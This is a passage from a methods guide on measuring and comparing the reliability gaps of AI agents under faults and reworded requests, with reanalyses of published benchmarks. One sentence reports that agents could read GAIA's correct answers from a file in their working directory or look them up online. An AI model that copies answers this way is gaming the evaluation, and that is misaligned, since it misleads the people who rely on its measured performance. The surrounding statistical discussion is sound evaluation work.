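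The paired d is most useful for planning a test, since together with the number of tasks it determines a paired t-test's chance of finding the gap. But a d from an earlier test applies to a new one only if both use the same number of runs per task. A tester who finds a d of 0.66 with five runs per task might calculate that 20 tasks are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If the new test runs each task only once, d falls to 0.30 and the tester needs about 90 tasks.

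Confusing the versions of d causes similar errors. Brysbaert shows that planning software calculates a sample size of 52 participants for a paired d of 0.4, but only 8 if the user enters 0.4 as a pooled d with a correlation of 0.95 between conditions.

### What to report first

Krishnamachari recommends giving the absolute effect first, in natural units, followed by the relative effect where it helps, the confidence interval, the conditions under which the result holds and, last, the significance test. A reader who stops after the first three items still has the substance of the result. If the faults in the 40-task example were timeouts on 20% of tool calls, the report could read:

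> The agent ran each of 40 tasks once under nominal conditions and once under stress, with a timeout on 20% of tool calls. It passed 85% of tasks nominally and 67.5% under stress, a loss of 17.5 percentage points (95% interval: 0.5 to 34.5 points), or 21% of its nominal success rate. It passed 10 tasks only under nominal conditions and 3 only under stress (mid-p McNemar test, p = .057).

The points come first because people can act on them. A manager can multiply 17.5 points by the number of bookings made during an outage and by the cost of a failed booking, but can't do the same with a d of 0.41.

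The counts belong in the report because readers can calculate every value in the table of effect sizes from the four numbers 24, 10, 3 and 3. They can't work out the counts from an effect size, since a d of 0.41 from 40 tasks would also fit a fall from 55% to 35%, which is a larger loss by a much weaker agent. For graded scores, the equivalent of the counts is the average and standard deviation in each condition, plus the standard deviation of the paired differences.

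Testers who expect others to pool their results or use them to plan new tests can add a standardized effect size after these figures. They should report it with its interval, the standard deviation in its denominator, and the number of runs averaged for each task.

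## What few tasks can and cannot show

If an agent passes all 20 tasks in a test, the usual formula for a 95% interval gives a range from 100% to 100%. The formula estimates the standard error from the spread of the scores, which is zero when every score is the same. But 20 successes do not show that the agent never fails. With less extreme results, the interval looks reasonable but is still usually too narrow in small tests.

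### How often the usual interval is wrong

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests to see how well the formula works. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of results for each rate, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They contained it less often with fewer questions, and bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

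They call this "a fairly catastrophic failure", which seems too strong for 100 questions, where the intervals are only about 9% too narrow. The description is fairer at 20 tasks. If an agent's true success rate is 90%, the usual interval contains that rate in only 88% of tests. Most of the misses come from the 12% of tests in which the agent passes every task and the interval has zero width.

The Wilson interval avoids this. For each possible true rate, it uses the spread that this rate would produce, and it keeps the rates that are compatible with the result:

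$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, $n$ is the number of tasks and $z$ is 1.96. For 20 passes out of 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%. For the 34 nominal passes in the 40-task example, it runs from 71% to 93%, compared with 74% to 96% for the usual formula. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely gives almost the same ranges. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one. They advise against the exact Clopper–Pearson interval because it is wider than necessary.

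The Wilson interval applies to one success rate, while a reliability gap compares two rates on the same tasks. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated paired comparisons, usually with a positive correlation between the two sets of results. With few questions, every non-Bayesian method fell well short of its stated coverage, and the Bayesian methods did much better. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Bayesian method that uses the pairing because it gives narrower intervals.

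The simulations somewhat favor the Bayesian methods because the true rates came from the same even distribution that the analysis assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues changed that distribution, the Bayesian intervals still generally covered the true value at least as often as the usual ones. For the 40 tasks, the choice of method matters little, since the two intervals for the gap differ by only 1 to 1.5 points at each end.

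### No losses in 20 tasks

Suppose an agent passes 20 tasks under nominal conditions and passes all of them again under stress. If stress makes the agent fail a share $q$ of such tasks, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-q)^{20}$. This chance is 5% when $q$ is 14%, so about 5% of such 20-task tests would miss a fault that makes the agent fail one task in seven.

If no task is lost, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tasks. That is 7% for 40 tasks, 3% for 100 and 1% for about 300. The bound also limits the gap on these tasks, because the gap equals losses minus gains and can't exceed the losses.

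Only runs in which the fault took effect count toward the bound. If that happened in only 14 of the 20 runs, the bound rises to 19%.

### The smallest gap a test can find

Before running a test, the tester can calculate its minimum detectable gap, the smallest true gap that it would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a gap when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true gap, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. The true gap must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

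$$\Delta_{\min}=\frac{2.80\,\sigma_D}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences, which is about 0.55 in the 40-task example.

| Tasks | Minimum detectable gap |
|---|---|
| 20 | 34 points |
| 40 | 24 points |
| 100 | 15 points |
| 400 | 8 points |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many tasks. The tester would need about 950 tasks to detect a 5-point gap. With 40 tasks, the tester would miss a true gap of 17.5 points about half the time.

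The formula is only approximate for very small tests, where a gap must span a minimum number of whole tasks to be significant. In the mid-p McNemar test, the minimum for p below .05 is five losses and no gains. With 20 tasks, an observed gap under 25 points therefore cannot be significant.

For tasks with one pass/fail run in each condition, $\sigma_D^2$ equals the share of discordant pairs minus the square of the gap. A gap is therefore easier to detect when an agent's results rarely change between conditions. If only 10% of pairs are discordant, 100 tasks are enough to detect a gap of about 8.5 points.

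Kotawala uses the same formula to judge finished tests, dividing the number of tasks in the test by the number needed to find a gap of the observed size. A gap that only just reaches p = .05 has a ratio of 0.49, so the test had about half the tasks it needed. The 40-task example has a ratio of about 0.5. Of 40 comparisons between language models, 11 had a ratio below 1, including all seven with differences of 2 points or less. All 23 with differences of more than 5 points had a ratio above 1. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single comparison the ratio contains the same information as the p-value, but a tester can use it to see how much larger the next test should be.

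Kotawala also checked the formula on real results. For three of the comparisons, a program repeatedly drew the recommended number of questions at random and ran McNemar's test. The test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of draws, close to the 80% target.

A shortcut based on Cohen's h can halve the calculated number of tasks. Suppose the success rates are 65% and 60% and the correlation between paired results is 0.3. The correct number of tasks is 1,028. A tester might instead calculate $2.80^2/h^2$ to get 736, then multiply by 1 − 0.3 to allow for the pairing, which gives 515. This is too low because 736 allows for the variance of only one condition, while a difference contains the variance of both. A test with 515 tasks would find the difference only about half the time. Kotawala reports that three of five formulas and calculators returned 736, while another returned 1,471, which leads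 to the right answer after the same adjustment. It is safest to calculate $\sigma_D$ directly.

No fixed number of tasks suits every decision. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed public agent tests with only some of their tasks to see when these would settle comparisons as reliably as the full set. On AppWorld, 15% of the tasks were enough, but SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, required 90%. On SWE-bench Lite, 27% of comparisons were still unresolved with 95% of the tasks.

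### Why significant results from weak tests are too large

Suppose the true gap is 10 points and the tester has 40 tasks. The standard error is 8.7 points, so only estimates above 17 points are significant. About one test in five produces such an estimate, and those estimates average 22 points, more than twice the true gap. With 400 tasks, 95% of tests produce a significant estimate, and those estimates average 10.3 points.

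Statisticians call this exaggeration a Type M error, for magnitude, and a significant result in the wrong direction a Type S error, for sign. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulated study with a 6% chance of finding its effect. The study's significant results overstated the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them had the wrong sign. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) presents evidence that underpowered experiments are widespread in language-processing research, and warns that publishing only significant results distorts the published record.

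A small test can detect a weak effect only when chance makes the effect look bigger. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* calls it a known fallacy to conclude that an effect must be strong because even a small test detected it.

An inflated estimate also makes the next test too small. A tester who plans for a 22-point gap would use 49 tasks, but detecting the true 10-point gap takes about 240. When the second test detects no gap, the tester may wrongly conclude that the agent has improved. It is better to plan for the smallest gap that would matter to users than for the gap measured in an earlier test.

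Picking the largest of several results similarly overstates the gap, with or without a significance test. If five faults each cause a true gap of 10 points and the five estimates are independent, the largest estimate will average about 20 points in a 40-task test. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that this bias inflated the top-ranked model's score by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points on 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified the inflation was 0.9 points, more than the typical margin by which a new model took the lead in 2025. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. A tester who wants to report the worst fault can avoid this bias by measuring that fault again on fresh tasks.

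### More tasks or more runs

Repeating each task reduces only part of the uncertainty. If the tester runs each of $n$ tasks $k$ times in each condition, the standard error of the gap is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_R^2/k}{n}}$$

Here $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation of the true gap across tasks, and $\sigma_R$ is the run-to-run standard deviation of the difference between one nominal and one stressed run. Adding runs shrinks only the second term, so reducing the first requires more tasks.

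Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of noise for many pairs of language models. When both models answered the same questions, run noise was usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 points to reach p < .05 with unpaired results and one answer per problem. Either pairing the results or averaging many answers per problem lowered this to 8 points, and doing both lowered it to between 2 and 4.

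Repeated runs may help less when testing faults than when comparing two similar models. Similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, so their true difference varies little from question to question. A missing tool can make some tasks impossible and not affect others, so the true gap can vary more between tasks. The table shows the minimum detectable gap for 200 runs in each condition, with a nominal success rate of 85% on every task.

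| Tasks and runs per task | Every task loses 17.5 points | Half the tasks lose 35 points | One task in five always fails under stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, 1 run | 11.7 points | 11.7 points | 11.6 points |
| 40 tasks, 5 runs | 11.7 points | 13.6 points | 17.8 points |
| 20 tasks, 10 runs | 11.7 points | 15.6 points | 23.3 points |

The average gap is about 17 points in all three cases. If every task suffers equally, it makes no difference how the tester divides the runs. If the harm falls on one task in five, 20 tasks with ten runs each would miss the gap about half the time, and even unlimited runs would only lower the detectable gap to 21 points. (Repeated runs also raise a paired Cohen's d, so a large d from 20 tasks is no reassurance.)

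Error bars based only on repeated runs omit the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. Wang criticizes the use of such bars in Terminal-Bench, which tests agents working at a computer's command line. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reanalyzed 22,198 runs from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks. The published intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When the intervals also accounted for the choice of tasks and differences between harnesses, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

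### A reanalysis of ReliabilityBench

Gupta tested agents on 20 tasks in ReliabilityBench. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are now old, but the statistical problem would be the same with any model. The main experiment ran each combination of three levels of rewording, two fault levels and two agent designs twice on every task. Each model therefore had 160 runs at each level of rewording, or eight on each task.

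With Gemini, 155 of 160 runs passed without rewording and 141 of 160 passed with the heaviest rewording, a loss of 8.75 percentage points. Half of the runs at each level included tool faults, so the 155 passes do not measure purely nominal performance.

The eight runs of each task are not independent. If all 160 runs at each level were, the loss would have a standard error of 2.9 points and be three standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about .003. A claim about similar tasks in general has to rest instead on 20 differences, one for each task, between its average results at the two levels. Whether those differences support such a claim depends on how the 14 lost passes were distributed across the tasks, and the paper reports only totals.

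| Distribution of the 14 lost passes | t-value | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 7 on each of 2 tasks | 1.5 | .16 |
| 2 on each of 7 tasks | 3.2 | .005 |
| 1 on each of 14 tasks | 6.7 | < .001 |

The same totals could therefore come from a general weakness or from two badly reworded requests. In the two-task case, even the p-value of .16 is too low, because a t-test is unreliable when 18 of the 20 differences are zero. A sign-flip test gives .50.

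Gupta suggests that tight intervals on rare failures may require 10,000 or more runs. If those runs used the same 20 tasks and the harm fell on two of them, the t-value would stay at about 1.5 however many runs the tester added. GPT-4o's loss of 10 passes out of 160 makes it less likely that Gemini's loss was due to chance variation between runs, but GPT-4o attempted the same 20 tasks, so its results have the same limitation.

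The evidence of harm is good if the claim is limited to these tasks and these rewordings. Publishing the 20 pairs of pass rates would let readers judge the wider claim.

Several other conclusions in the paper depend on differences of a few runs. Gupta reports that rate limits, which block an agent that sends too many requests, do the most harm. In that experiment, 75 of 80 runs passed with rate limits, 77 with a mixture of faults and 79 with timeouts. Even if all the runs were independent, the difference between rate limits and timeouts would be only 1.7 standard errors, and it is the largest of several possible comparisons. Under the heaviest rewording, the simpler ReAct agent passed 72 of 80 runs and the Reflexion agent passed 69, which is weak support for the claim that simpler designs are more robust.

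ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%). The difference of 13.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.7, so it is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. This calculation treats every fault as independent, but several may have occurred in the same task, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. A test would need about 160 independent faults per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

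### Tasks that share a source

Different tasks can also carry overlapping information. A tester might write eight booking requests and make five versions of each by changing the cities and dates. An agent that can't handle one version will often fail the other four, so the 40 tasks are worth fewer than 40 independent ones. This dependence is called clustering. If each source supplies $m$ tasks, the variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

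$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here $\rho$ measures how similar tasks from the same source are, from 0 (no more alike than any other tasks) to 1 (identical). If $\rho$ is 0.5 for the gaps on the 40 booking tasks, the design effect is 3. The 40 tasks then give only as much information as about 13 independent ones, and the test's minimum detectable gap rises from 24 to 42 points.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect of using fewer templates in GSM-Symbolic, which generates mathematics problems from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across repeated draws of problems. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it rose to 9.2 points. The usual 95% intervals stayed about as wide, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

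The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, where tasks from the same software project are less alike. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of from the whole set raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks gave about as much precision as 26 randomly chosen ones.

These figures measure similarity among scores, which can be quite different from similarity among gaps. Subtraction can make gaps less alike by removing difficulty that affects both conditions equally, but a fault that hits all the tasks using one tool can make them more alike. Kotawala calculated $\rho$ for differences between neighboring models on a test with 14 subjects and about 860 questions in each. The median was 0.001, but one pair had a value of 0.036, which gave a design effect of 31.5 because each subject had so many questions. Allowing for this effect raised the number of questions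 needed to confirm a 6.6-point difference from 432 to 13,621, more than the test contained.

A common remedy is to resample whole sources in a bootstrap, but this fails when there are few sources. In Qiu's tests, the bootstrap intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates. They never contained it when all tasks came from one software project, because there was no other project to resample. Qiu got better results by estimating $\rho$ from other data and widening the usual interval by the square root of the design effect. Coverage for single-attempt success rates then returned to 93–98% on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic sets.

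Those other data can come from earlier tests of similar systems. On SWE-bench Verified, results from three earlier systems predicted the extra spread for a typical new system nearly as well as results from ten. If no earlier results exist, Qiu recommends a pilot with several tasks from each of at least 15 sources. Reworded versions of one request count as one source, so they should all go in either the pilot or the main test.

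### Errors that more tasks do not remove

Many tests use a language model as a judge to grade open-ended answers. If the judge is too lenient, grading more answers narrows the uncertainty interval but leaves the scores too high. Messing demonstrated this kind of problem with 4,676 comparisons of chatbot answers, graded by three judges with five wordings of the instructions. Messing treated the average over all the judges and wordings as the true value. When a single judge and wording graded 2,000 comparisons, intervals meant to contain that value 95% of the time did so only 78% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the intervals did reasonably well because they were wide enough to cover the judge's error.

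On a safety test with 141 answers, differences between judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score. Another 17% came from judges disagreeing about particular answers. Variation between repeats of the same grading contributed less than 0.5%, so a tester who reruns one judge to check its reliability would miss most of the variance that grading introduces.

A judge's leniency cancels out of the reliability gap if it is equal in both conditions. A judge biases the gap if it treats stressed answers differently, for example by giving credit for a polite explanation of why the booking failed. Suppose this bias varies between judges with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 400 tasks, choosing one judge at random raises the standard error of the gap from 2.8 to 5.7 points and the minimum detectable gap from 8 to 16. Averaging three judges lowers the minimum detectable gap to 11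 points. With only one judge, adding tasks cannot bring it below 14.

Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share, so the tester should also compare some of the judges' grades with human grades in each condition. ReliabilityBench uses no judge, so this bias doesn't affect its results.

### Dividing a fixed budget

If suitable tasks already exist, the tester should use each of them once in each condition before repeating any. As the table of 200 runs shows, new tasks reduce both kinds of noise and are never a worse choice than extra runs. Messing found the same on MMLU, where asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget on new questions first and on new wordings once the questions ran out.

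A few repeats are still worthwhile, because a test with one run per task can't show how much the runs vary. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) propose running every task once and a random subset twice. They tried this on 880 programming tasks, running 220 of them a second time for a total of 1,100 runs, to estimate the score that five runs of every task would give. In 15 of 16 model configurations, the intervals for this estimate were narrower on average than those from 1,100 runs drawn at random from the full set, and the median reduction was 30.6%. The intervals apply only to those 880 tasks, so a claim about new tasks also has to allow for uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

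Repeats become more attractive when tasks are expensive to write. If preparing a task costs $c_T$ and a pair of runs, one nominal and one stressed, costs $c_R$, the best number of runs per task in each condition is

$$k=\sqrt{\frac{c_T}{c_R}\cdot\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_T^2}}$$

Suppose adding a task takes as many resources as ten pairs of runs. If half the tasks lose 35 points under stress, as in the middle column of the earlier table, about ten runs per task is best. If one task in five always fails, four or five is best, because including enough of the affected tasks matters more. A small pilot with repeated runs can provide rough values of $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_T$.

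When a judge grades the answers, some of the budget should go to more judges. On the safety test, going from one judge and one prompt wording to three of each cut the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The largest design, with five wordings and eight repeats, cost 120 times as much as the original and cut the projected error by only a further 5%.

With a fixed number of tasks, testing more kinds of fault makes it harder to detect a gap for any one of them. Suppose a tester runs each of 400 tasks once under nominal conditions and once under stress, dividing the stressed runs equally among five kinds of fault. The test can detect an average gap as small as 8 points across all five. Each kind of fault has only 80 tasks, so the minimum detectable gap for one kind is 17 points, or 21 with a Bonferroni correction for five tests. With only two kinds of fault, each would have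 200 tasks, and the minimum detectable gap would fall to 11 points before correction.

If the tester instead assigns faults in proportion to how often they occur in service, a type of fault that makes up 5% of incidents will appear in only 20 of the 400 runs. Those runs are enough to include the fault in the average, but the test could miss a 30-point gap for it. A rare fault that could do serious damage needs more runs than its share of incidents would give it, and the tester can then weight its results by its frequency in service when calculating the average.

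When tasks are scarce, the tester can run every fault on every task and compare each fault with the same nominal runs. Every gap then depends on the nominal runs, so they are worth repeating more often. If run-to-run noise is similar in every condition, the best ratio of nominal runs to runs with any one fault is the square root of the number of faults. With five faults, that is about two to one on each task.

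## Comparing gaps between systems

A claim that one system is more robust than another is about the difference between their gaps, so the test should be of that difference. Many comparisons test each gap separately instead, which can make one system seem more fragile without good evidence. Suppose a second agent attempts the same 40 tasks as the agent in the running example. It loses 12 tasks under stress and gains 3, so its gap is 22.5 points (mid-p = .02), compared with 17.5 points (mid-p = .057) for the first agent. Only the second agent's gap is significant at the 5% level, but the two gaps differ by just 5 points. If they vary independently, the difference has a standard error of 12.6 points and a 95% interval from −20 to 30, so the test gives almost no evidence about which agent is more robust.

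Checking whether the two confidence intervals overlap leads to the opposite mistake of missing a significant difference. If two independent gaps have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gaps are 3.9 standard errors apart, but a difference of 2.8 standard errors is already significant at the 5% level.

### Testing the difference

The tester can subtract one agent's loss from the other's on each task, average the differences, and then either calculate a standard error or bootstrap by resampling whole tasks. McNemar's test no longer applies, because with one pass/fail run per condition, each task's difference can be any integer from −2 to 2.

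If the two gaps have the same spread $\sigma_D$ across tasks, the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ between them is

$$n=\frac{2.80^2\cdot 2\sigma_D^2\,(1-c)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $c$ is the correlation between the agents' losses across tasks. When $c$ is zero, a difference of size $\delta$ requires twice as many tasks as a single gap of the same size. A difference half that size requires eight times as many. The number of runs increases even more, because testing two agents in two conditions takes four runs per task rather than two. The table uses the spread of 0.55 from the 40-task example.

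| What the tester wants to detect | Tasks | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| One gap of 17.5 points | 77 | 155 |
| A difference of 17.5 points between two gaps | 155 | 620 |
| A difference of 8.75 points between two gaps | 620 | 2,480 |

Testing both agents on the same tasks helps if both are vulnerable on the same ones. This is plausible, since faults lower scores much more on some tasks than on others. In the tests by Iannillo and colleagues, faults lowered the score by 97% on a task that relied on live data about games and by 19% on a unit-conversion task. A correlation of 0.5 would halve the numbers in the last two rows.

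Iannillo and colleagues tested whether the reliability gap differed between two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. Faults lowered the completion rate by 3.6 percentage points for gpt-oss-20B and 5.8 for gpt-oss-120B. Both drops were significant, but the 2.2-point difference between them was not (interval −3.0 to 7.5). Confirming a difference that small would take roughly 12 times as much data.

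Comparing only the stressed results would have exaggerated the effect of faults. The larger model's completion rate under faults was 4.4 percentage points lower than the smaller model's, but half of that difference was also present without faults.

The paper's title states that "scale does not purchase fault tolerance", which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. The estimated effect of model size on the share of its score that each agent kept was −0.009, with an interval from −0.39 to 0.37. Agents kept only about 0.40 of their score on average, so the interval allows a large advantage for either the larger or the smaller model. The paper acknowledges that the interval is wide.

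### Nominal skill gets in the way

Even a precisely measured difference between gaps may reflect skill more than robustness, because a system with a low nominal score has fewer points to lose. If a missing tool makes a random fifth of tasks impossible for every agent, an agent that normally passes 90% of tasks loses 18 points and one that normally passes 30% loses 6, though both handle the fault equally well. Adjusting for this requires an assumption about how much an ordinary system with a given nominal score would lose.

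Researchers in image classification dealt with this problem before agent testing existed. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, a set of photographs degraded by noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions. It has 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), gives the formula for relative corruption error:

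$$\text{Relative CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

$E_{s,c}$ is the classifier's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and $E_{\text{clean}}$ is its error rate on undamaged images. Since a rise in errors is a fall in accuracy, the formula divides the classifier's reliability gap by the gap for AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012, on the same corruption. The final score is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions.

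*Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) explains that the adjustment keeps better performance on clean images from being mistaken for robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible changes in relative robustness between AlexNet and the much more accurate ResNet classifiers, while the 2018 version had suggested a decline. Newer classifiers did better on corrupted images mostly because they were more accurate overall.

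Relative corruption error is only a partial remedy. It corrects for the difficulty of each corruption, but a classifier that is always wrong still gets a perfect score because its gap is zero. Scores also depend on the reference system, because a fault that barely affects it gets a large weight. Suppose agent A loses 10 points to timeouts and 20 to missing tools, while agent B loses 20 and 10. With a reference agent that loses 10 and 40 points, A scores 0.75 and B 1.13, so A looks more robust. With a reference that loses 40 and 10, the scores are reversed.

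### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, replaced the single reference system with a curve fitted to many. In the notation used here, effective robustness is

$$\rho = p_S-\beta(p_N)$$

where $\beta(p_N)$ is the stressed accuracy that the curve predicts for an ordinary system with nominal accuracy $p_N$. A positive value means that the system does better under stress than its nominal accuracy would suggest. The curve is a straight line on the log-odds scale. Because a system can also raise its effective robustness by getting worse under nominal conditions, the paper asks that a robustness method improve stressed accuracy as well.

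Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 classifiers under 213 test conditions. Classifiers that were more robust to artificial corruptions were often little or no more robust to natural changes, such as a newly collected set of photographs. Most techniques meant to improve robustness did not help with natural changes. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data.

Later work supported the method but also found limits. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a close linear relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy in many settings, but a weaker one for some artificial corruptions. Injected tool faults are also artificial, so agents tested with them may not follow such a line. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that the choice of nominal test matters when models have different training data. Some models trained on captioned web images seemed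 unusually robust when the researchers adjusted only for ImageNet accuracy, but the advantage shrank when they adjusted for accuracy on several ordinary test sets.

The result of a comparison can depend on the shape of the curve. The table again compares system X, which falls from 90% to 80%, and system Y, which falls from 50% to 42%, using two possible curves. Faults halve an ordinary system's odds of success on the first curve and remove 15% of its successes on the second.

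| | Stressed score | Predicted if odds halve | Effective robustness | Predicted if 15% of successes are lost | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 81.8% | −1.8 points | 76.5% | +3.5 points |
| Y | 42% | 33.3% | +8.7 points | 42.5% | −0.5 points |

Y is more robust than expected on one curve and slightly less robust on the other. Determining which curve fits better requires accurate results from many systems over a wide range of skill. An agent test with a dozen systems and a few dozen tasks rarely provides enough data, so testers should at least plot stressed scores against nominal scores to let readers see whether two systems are close enough in skill to compare directly.

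### Fifteen models under three kinds of disturbance

Rabanser and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison of agents, testing 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they kept only the 26 of its 50 airline tasks that an earlier audit had found free of errors.

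Each model attempted every task five times under nominal conditions. To test rewording, the researchers had GPT-4o write five versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In the fault test, each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, usually a timeout, a server error, a rate limit or a lost connection. In the environment test, they changed the format of the data and tools, for example by renaming fields or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM.

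Their robustness score is the share retained, capped at 1:

$$R=\min\left(\frac{p_S}{p_N},\,1\right)$$

The latest scores are on the project's dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

| Disturbance | Lowest score | Median | Highest score | Agents at 0.95 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12 of 15 |
| Changed formats | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 9 of 15 |
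| Rewording | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 2 of 15 |

These scores support Rabanser and colleagues' finding of a ceiling for faults and changed formats, but give less support to their claim that rewording separates the models. Rewording lowers the typical score most, but the distance between the best and worst agents is about the same for all three disturbances. Three agents account for most of the spread in the fault scores, while the rewording scores are spread fairly evenly.

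The ceiling also depends on how hard the tests were. Lasting faults occurred in only about 2% of calls, so a fault score of 1.00 shows only that an agent copes with rare faults. The researchers note that the environment test omits many changes that occur in practice, such as new versions of a tool.

The effect of rewording depends on the tasks. On Princeton University's *Robustness on GAIA* page, rewording scores for 12 agents range from 0.60 to 0.94, while the corresponding τ-bench page shows a range of 0.74 to 1.00 for 13 agents. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service agent has few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited damage, while on GAIA it can start a different web search. Some of the loss may also come from flaws in the rewordings. The filter that the paper describes removes stray formatting and very short texts but does not check meaning.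 GAIA requires an almost exact match with the correct answer, so a rewording that dropped a detail about the required format could make a good agent fail.

Flaws in the nominal test can also distort these scores. Before the final version, the team found that agents could read GAIA's correct answers from a file in their working directory or look them up on public websites. An agent that copies the answer depends less on working tools, so such leaks could hide a gap as well as inflate accuracy. The team blocked access to both sources and reran the tests.

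### What the cap does to the score

The cap treats luck unevenly. Suppose an agent passes each of 26 tasks 80% of the time, with or without faults, and runs each task once per condition. Its true ratio is 1. By chance, it will sometimes pass more tasks under stress and sometimes fewer. The cap turns every lucky result into 1 but leaves the unlucky ones below 1, so the average score must be below 1 too. If the uncapped ratio has a small standard deviation $\sigma$ around 1, then

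$$\mathbb{E}[R]\approx 1-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

For this agent, $\sigma$ is about 0.14, so the average score is about 0.95, which a reader would mistake for a real 5% loss.

The penalty is larger for weaker agents because the same amount of noise is a larger share of a low score. An agent that passes 30% of the time in both conditions would average 0.86. More accurate agents would therefore tend to look more robust even if faults did not affect any agent's performance. More runs reduce the penalty, and with five per condition the 80% agent would average 0.98. These figures assume that every task is equally hard. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which reduces the variation between runs and therefore the penalty.

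The size of the penalty in the published scores depends on how many runs each condition had. Rabanser and colleagues specify five nominal runs and five rewordings but don't say how many runs the fault and environment tests used. On Princeton University's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, one agent has a nominal accuracy of 73.8% and a fault score of 0.98, so it passed about 72.4% of its runs under faults. A single run of 26 tasks can't produce a pass rate between 69.2% and 73.1%, so the fault test probably used several runs per task. The environment test may have used only one, because all four of its scores below 1 match a whole number of passes out of 26.

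The dashboard's consistency scores allow a rough estimate of the noise. They average 0.73, which implies a run-to-run variance of about 0.08 on a typical task. With five runs per condition and typical accuracy, agents unaffected by faults would average about 0.98. The actual average for faults is 0.97, so noise could explain around half of the apparent loss. The average for rewording is 0.86, which is far too low for noise to explain.

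The cap also hides real gains. An agent that improved from 60% to 66% after a format change would score 1, the same as an agent with no change. If it fell from 60% to 54% under another disturbance, its average score would be 0.95, although the gain and loss cancel out. Because the cap penalizes variation between runs, an inconsistent agent is penalized twice in the overall reliability score, which already includes consistency. Publishing the uncapped ratio with a confidence interval would avoid these problems.

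### Whether reliability is separate from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues want a measure of reliability that does not simply reward accuracy. Of two agents with the same accuracy, one may always fail on the same tasks while the other fails on different tasks each time. Engineers can find and fix consistent failures, or keep the agent away from those tasks, but they can't do this with unpredictable ones. The researchers also argue that separate measures give developers something specific to improve. In their results, accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases while overall reliability improved only slightly.

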